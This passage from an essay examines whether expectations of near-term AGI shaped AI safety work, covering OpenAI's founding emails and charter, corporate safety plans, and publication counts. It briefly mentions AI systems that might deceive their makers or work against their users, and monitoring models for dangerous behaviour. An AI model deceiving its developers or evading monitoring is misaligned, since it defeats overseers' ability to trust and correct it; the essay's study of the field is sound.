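But Altman's argument contains no date and rests on only two premises, that nobody can stop AI and that Google would be a worse winner. Expecting AI soon makes such a race more urgent, but fear of a rival turns it into a reason to build. Musk felt that fear strongly. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him writing in 2016 that DeepMind was "causing me extreme mental stress".

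According to another early email, which OpenAI has released, nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". Andrew Ng held a similar belief and saw it as a reason not to work on AI's dangers. OpenAI wanted to build AI, so it treated the belief as a reason to hire the people most likely to have those ideas.

The emails were private, so nobody wrote them to impress the public. However, Altman was writing to Musk, who was rich and already afraid of DeepMind, so he had good reason to choose an argument Musk would like. Parties to a lawsuit also release the messages that help their side. The emails show which arguments persuaded the founders, but not whether they would have tried to build AGI without those arguments.

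OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, described the timeline to AGI as uncertain but gave forecasts a formal role. The company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter therefore treated racing as acceptable while AGI was far off and dangerous once it was close. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a short timeline served only as an excuse to race.

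### Plans made for this decade

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company said superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and it set aside a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date for this effort. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use many copies of it to do alignment work.

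Soares and Fallenstein had taken the opposite approach in their 2014 agenda, choosing problems that people could not safely hand over to machines. They argued that a highly intelligent system with reasons to deceive its makers couldn't be trusted with any research, least of all research on making AI correctable. It makes sense for people to do that work themselves if they have decades, but if they have only four years, delegation may be the only way to get enough done. The deadline was not the only difference, since by 2023 language models could already help with research, but this is probably the clearest case of a deadline changing the kind of safety work people planned.

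Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team despite its deadline. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI had not announced a longer timeline in the meantime. A company can evidently expect superintelligence within years and still give safety less than it promised, which supports the opposing reading better than anything in the founding emails.

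Anthropic, which Amodei, Olah and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, openly based its arguments on the prospect of fast AI progress. In its March 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said that AI might have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, perhaps beginning within the coming decade. Its main evidence was that models had improved steadily when trained with more computing power. Amodei and Olah had avoided such claims in 2016, when they were trying to win over sceptical colleagues.

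Anthropic planned for the possibilities that safety would be easy, intermediate or very hard. Its research included studying the inner workings of models and training AI to help supervise other AI. Most of these topics would still be worth studying if advanced AI arrived later, but the case for building the most advanced models now would be weaker. Anthropic argued that its researchers needed access to very capable systems because some safety problems appear only in them. If progress were slow, the researchers could wait and study what others had built.

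This argument justifies both building AI and working on safety, so critics can call it convenient. Neither the statement nor the timeline can show whether they are right. A company's actions when its business and safety plans conflict are a better test, and OpenAI's 2023 team did badly on it.

### Forecasts as assumptions and triggers

Google DeepMind stated its timing assumptions in April 2025, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The company thought it plausible that by 2030 developers would build AI that matched the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It also assumed that this AI would come from current methods and that progress would be fairly continuous, although AI might speed up its own development.

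DeepMind's plan therefore favoured safeguards that developers could add to existing systems quickly, such as using AI to help people check another AI's answers and monitoring models for dangerous behaviour. Like MIRI's second agenda nine years earlier, the plan depended on forecasts about both timing and method. Slower research would become more attractive if the expected date moved to 2060, and much of the plan would need replacing, whatever the date, if people abandoned neural networks.

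By late 2026 a forecast could also trigger a company's own safety rules. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes such acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

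The filing is not a neutral forecast, because a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks early and some commercial reason to sound far ahead. This statement would not have satisfied a rule that required an observed speed-up. Anthropic had written its policy so that it would not have to wait for such evidence, the opposite of what Hanson advised in 2019.

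## Publication counts and sociological studies

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical aspects. An earlier version of this headcount gave about 300 technical researchers for 2022. These totals are reasonable guesses, but the yearly curve behind them is a poor guide to when people joined the field. It uses each organisation's estimated current staff for every year since its founding, so it doesn't show when existing organisations hired. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, appear in the data from 2010, when the company was founded.

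Papers have dates, so they make a better yearly record, but somebody has to decide which ones are about safety.

### What counts as a safety paper

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, and that yearly output grew by 312%. These articles made up only about 2% of all AI research. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, found almost the same growth from 2017 to 2022. AI research as a whole more than doubled in those years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share at most roughly doubled.

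ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines the field very broadly, as research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few bad side effects, in real use. That includes work on biased data, explaining a model's decisions and coping with corrupted inputs. The definition ordinarily leaves out research agendas, so it would probably miss "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". ETO's classifier also learned partly from rules of thumb that drew on a paper's publication year, among other clues. If it learned to treat recent papers as more likely to be about safety, ETO's figures overstate the growth.

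*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition, limited to the most advanced systems and to AI that pursues the wrong goals. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICML, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It put fairness, reliability and most work on explaining models into categories other than safety.

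| Year | Share about safety | Number about safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

A third count, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, is meant to cover papers aimed at the safety of transformative AI. It lists 92 technical papers for 2019, ten times as many as the conference count, partly because it includes journals and unpublished manuscripts. Its coverage is best for 17 organisations that work on safety. The number of technical papers it lists for them fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. The compilers couldn't explain the drop, but suggested that the pandemic, missing papers or a move to blog posts might be responsible.

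Even a count this narrow leads to disputes about what to include. One researcher complained that the database listed DeepMind's papers on robustness but left out very similar work by university students. The compiler replied that he would rather drop most of DeepMind's robustness papers too, because people would have written them even if nobody were worried about transformative AI. This test is sensible for a study of neglect, but it requires guessing what researchers would have done without that worry.

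There is no agreed definition of AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that it includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, and argue that many people in the field don't use the term that way. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, avoid the question by tracking robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and learning what to reward.

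### Growth before and after ChatGPT

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) reports a marked increase in publications from 2015, based on a search of databases for the years 1985 to 2019. Musk's gift and FLI's first grants also came in 2015. Expert forecasts had not clearly shortened by then, so at first sight money seems to explain the increase better than shorter timelines do.

But the grants can't account for much of this increase. Interpretability contributed the most, and the growing topics mostly served near-term uses of AI in areas such as medicine and transport. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Topics closer to AGI, such as how to interrupt an AI or stop it from gaming its reward, got much less attention. The broad count seems to have risen mainly because people were putting machine learning to practical use, which they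 could do without expecting AGI soon or receiving safety grants.

The conference papers are closer to the kind of safety work that long timelines might have discouraged. Their share tripled between 2019 and 2022, although survey respondents in both years gave even odds of human-level machines by 2060. By then there were more workable problems and more funding than in 2015. However, the numbers are tiny, and a few dozen people whose own timelines had shortened could have written the 39 extra papers. GPT-3 had no obvious immediate effect, since the share was the same in 2021 as in 2020.

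The share rose most in 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. By then ChatGPT had been out for over a year, and the pooled forecast had moved 13 years closer. This is the best evidence in the publication record that shorter timelines led to more safety work.

The topics of these papers suggest that chatbots are another explanation. Over all eight years, 81% of the safety papers are about interpretability, alignment training, resistance to adversarial inputs, safeguards, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 3% are about deception by AI, the theory of ideal agents, or controlling AI that might be working against its users. A company that sells a chatbot needs most of the work in the first group whatever it believes about AGI, and chatbots also gave researchers something to experiment on. But a person worried about AGI might choose interpretability too, so the topics don't prove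 this explanation.

Safety grants don't explain much of the recent growth either, since most of the new work came from people outside the movement that had called for it for 20 years. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had one, which is probably a slight undercount.

A sudden funding change unrelated to timelines would be a better test. Something like this happened in 2021, when Jaan Tallinn's grants, many of them for AI safety, rose to between $15 million and $20 million. According to Timelines Wiki, most of the rise was due to the price of Ethereum, combined with a pledge he had made in 2020. Safety papers at the three conferences went from 31 to 48 the following year, but it isn't clear from the totals whether Tallinn funded any of the 17 additional papers.

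### Why yearly totals can't settle the question

Suppose that a fraction π of researchers have short timelines. Safety papers make up a share a of their output and a share b of everyone else's. The overall share is then:

s = π × a + (1 − π) × b

If safety makes up 5% of the work of researchers with short timelines and 0.5% of everyone else's, an overall share of 1% means that 11% of researchers have short timelines. The share could rise to 4.2% because that group grew to 82% of the field. But the yearly totals would be the same if nobody changed their timeline and new grants or new problems led both groups to do 4.2 times as much safety work.

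Papers also appear well after the decisions behind them. Someone who chose a safety topic for a doctorate in 2018 might still have been publishing the results in 2023. The three conferences also accepted more than four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so many of the authors must have been new. Safety's share could have grown because newcomers liked the subject, even if no established researcher changed direction. Following the same people's forecasts and publications over several years would show whether established researchers changed direction or newcomers accounted for the growth.

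Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, and 6,772 with Chinese authors. These are 4.5% of ETO's total for American AI research and 1.5% of its total for Chinese AI research. Yet in the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level machines sooner than those who had studied in North America. If timelines were the main influence, China's share would probably be higher than America's. The comparison is rough because ETO counts articles in English and many people who study in Asia work elsewhere. Chinese output was also growing much faster.

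### What scholars think made the field grow

Scholars who have studied AI safety disagree about what made the field grow, and so about what had held it back. Burden and colleagues give most of the credit to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and to deep learning. Until about 2014, they write, the work was largely theoretical, and many of its problems seemed intractable, partly because researchers were trying to restrain a machine that could, by definition, outsmart them. The book and deep learning then attracted people and money, and deep learning made experiments possible by giving researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like.

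In this history, careful forecasting was among the activities that developed after the field had started to grow. It made the problem look urgent but didn't set off the growth. Burden and colleagues openly want the field to expand, and they offer no way to separate the book's effect from the technology's. Still, advocates would have had no obvious reason to play down timelines.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study led by Shazeda Ahmed, looks instead at how people in the field organise themselves. It describes a community that grew out of effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and that maintains itself through forecasting, web forums, career advice, research papers and prize competitions. A student who joins through a reading group may pick up short timelines along with the community's other views, as the reverse reading predicts. Because the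 study is about people who joined, it can help to explain why they agree with one another, but not why thousands of other researchers never took an interest.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the disagreement over AGI to different views of history rather than to technical knowledge. It contrasts "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, with sceptics. The two camps differ over whether intelligence needs a living body, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what shape technological progress takes. Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but believes a steeper curve always follows. People who share this view will tend to expect AGI sooner, and expect it to matter more, than those who reject it.

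In this version of the common-cause reading, the cause is a theory of history. It works best for people who have argued about AGI in public, since those are the people Fisher and Severini discuss. They also cite Hinton's remark that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed". Temperament can't be the whole explanation in his case, because he started warning the public only after he changed his mind about the technology.

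### Rival explanations for the neglect

In 1973 the Lighthill report criticised progress in AI, and Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its support for the field. Interest fell again in the late 1980s, and most researchers concentrated on narrower problems. Some came to see any talk of superintelligence as hype that could bring on another collapse. Researchers who feared this had a reason to avoid the subject even if they privately expected AGI within 20 years.

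The same history could also have reasonably lengthened people's timelines, since someone who has watched several forecasts fail will be slow to believe the next one. In that case long timelines did contribute to the neglect, but the failed promises came first. This explanation is weaker for the years after 2012, when companies were competing to hire machine learning researchers, few of whom had to worry about funding. Researchers' dislike of hype has lasted, though. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. About 5% named hype, and 3% named existential risk.

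A shortage of workable problems would discourage safety work however far off AGI seemed, because researchers have to produce results long before it arrives. The history by Burden and colleagues supports this explanation, as does the growth in topics that researchers can test on existing models. The explanation also fits 2016 to 2022, when safety work grew but the pooled forecast did not change. But the shortage was never complete, since about 300 teams proposed projects when FLI offered funding in 2015.

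Weak AI systems can cause both a shortage of research problems and a belief that AGI is far away, though the shortage doesn't by itself cause the belief. Better systems changed both at once, which makes the years after ChatGPT hard to interpret.

Academic rewards are another possible cause that hardly depends on when AGI arrives. A doctoral student needs publications within about five years, whether AGI is 15 years away or 50. If the surest way to publish is to beat the best score on a standard test, few students will choose a problem that has no test. Burden and colleagues seem to agree that this matters, since they argue that better ways of measuring progress on safety would encourage more research.

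The direct evidence is mixed. From 2018 to 2023, the average safety article in ETO's count had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so broadly defined safety research did receive attention, though a few popular topics may account for much of that average. Work on transformative AI was a riskier career choice, since in 2020 the bibliographic database recorded 161 technical blog posts and other web pages but only 82 papers. There is no strong reason to think that these rewards led researchers to expect longer timelines.

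The warnings also came mostly from outside the field. Fisher and Severini trace many of the ideas to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist better known for science fiction, and to Kurzweil, whom critics often accuse of making religious arguments. The astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in a coming Singularity to belief in the Rapture. According to Timelines Wiki, safety work until about 2012 had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. The Singularity Institute later sold the "Singularity" brand.

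Researchers who distrust the people giving a warning can ignore it whatever their own timelines are. They may also associate short timelines with the group they distrust, and avoid such views for that reason. It is hard to know how often this happened, and causation may also run the other way, since outsiders were left to work on the subject alone partly because insiders had shown no interest. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own. This freed them from some of the burdens of academia but made them easier for academics to overlook.

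Finally, some researchers cared about harm from AI but focused on harms that were already happening. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues drew 4,260 usable responses, and the most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%), while 4% named alignment and control. This suggests that most researchers would put something other than existential risk first. It doesn't show that nearly everyone dismisses that risk, because people could give only one answer and fewer than 8% of those invited completed the survey.

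Someone could expect AGI in 15 years and still work on biased software, because that harm is certain and its victims are alive today. But one reason to rank a danger low is that it is far off, so this explanation is harder than the others to separate from timelines. Studying the failures of current systems may make AGI look further off, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Competition from work on present harms can't explain much of the early neglect, because for a long time there was little such work. Juric and colleagues found that, over 35 years, the two journals with the most articles on AI ethics published just 32 each. For most of that time, the great majority of AI researchers were not working on present harms either.
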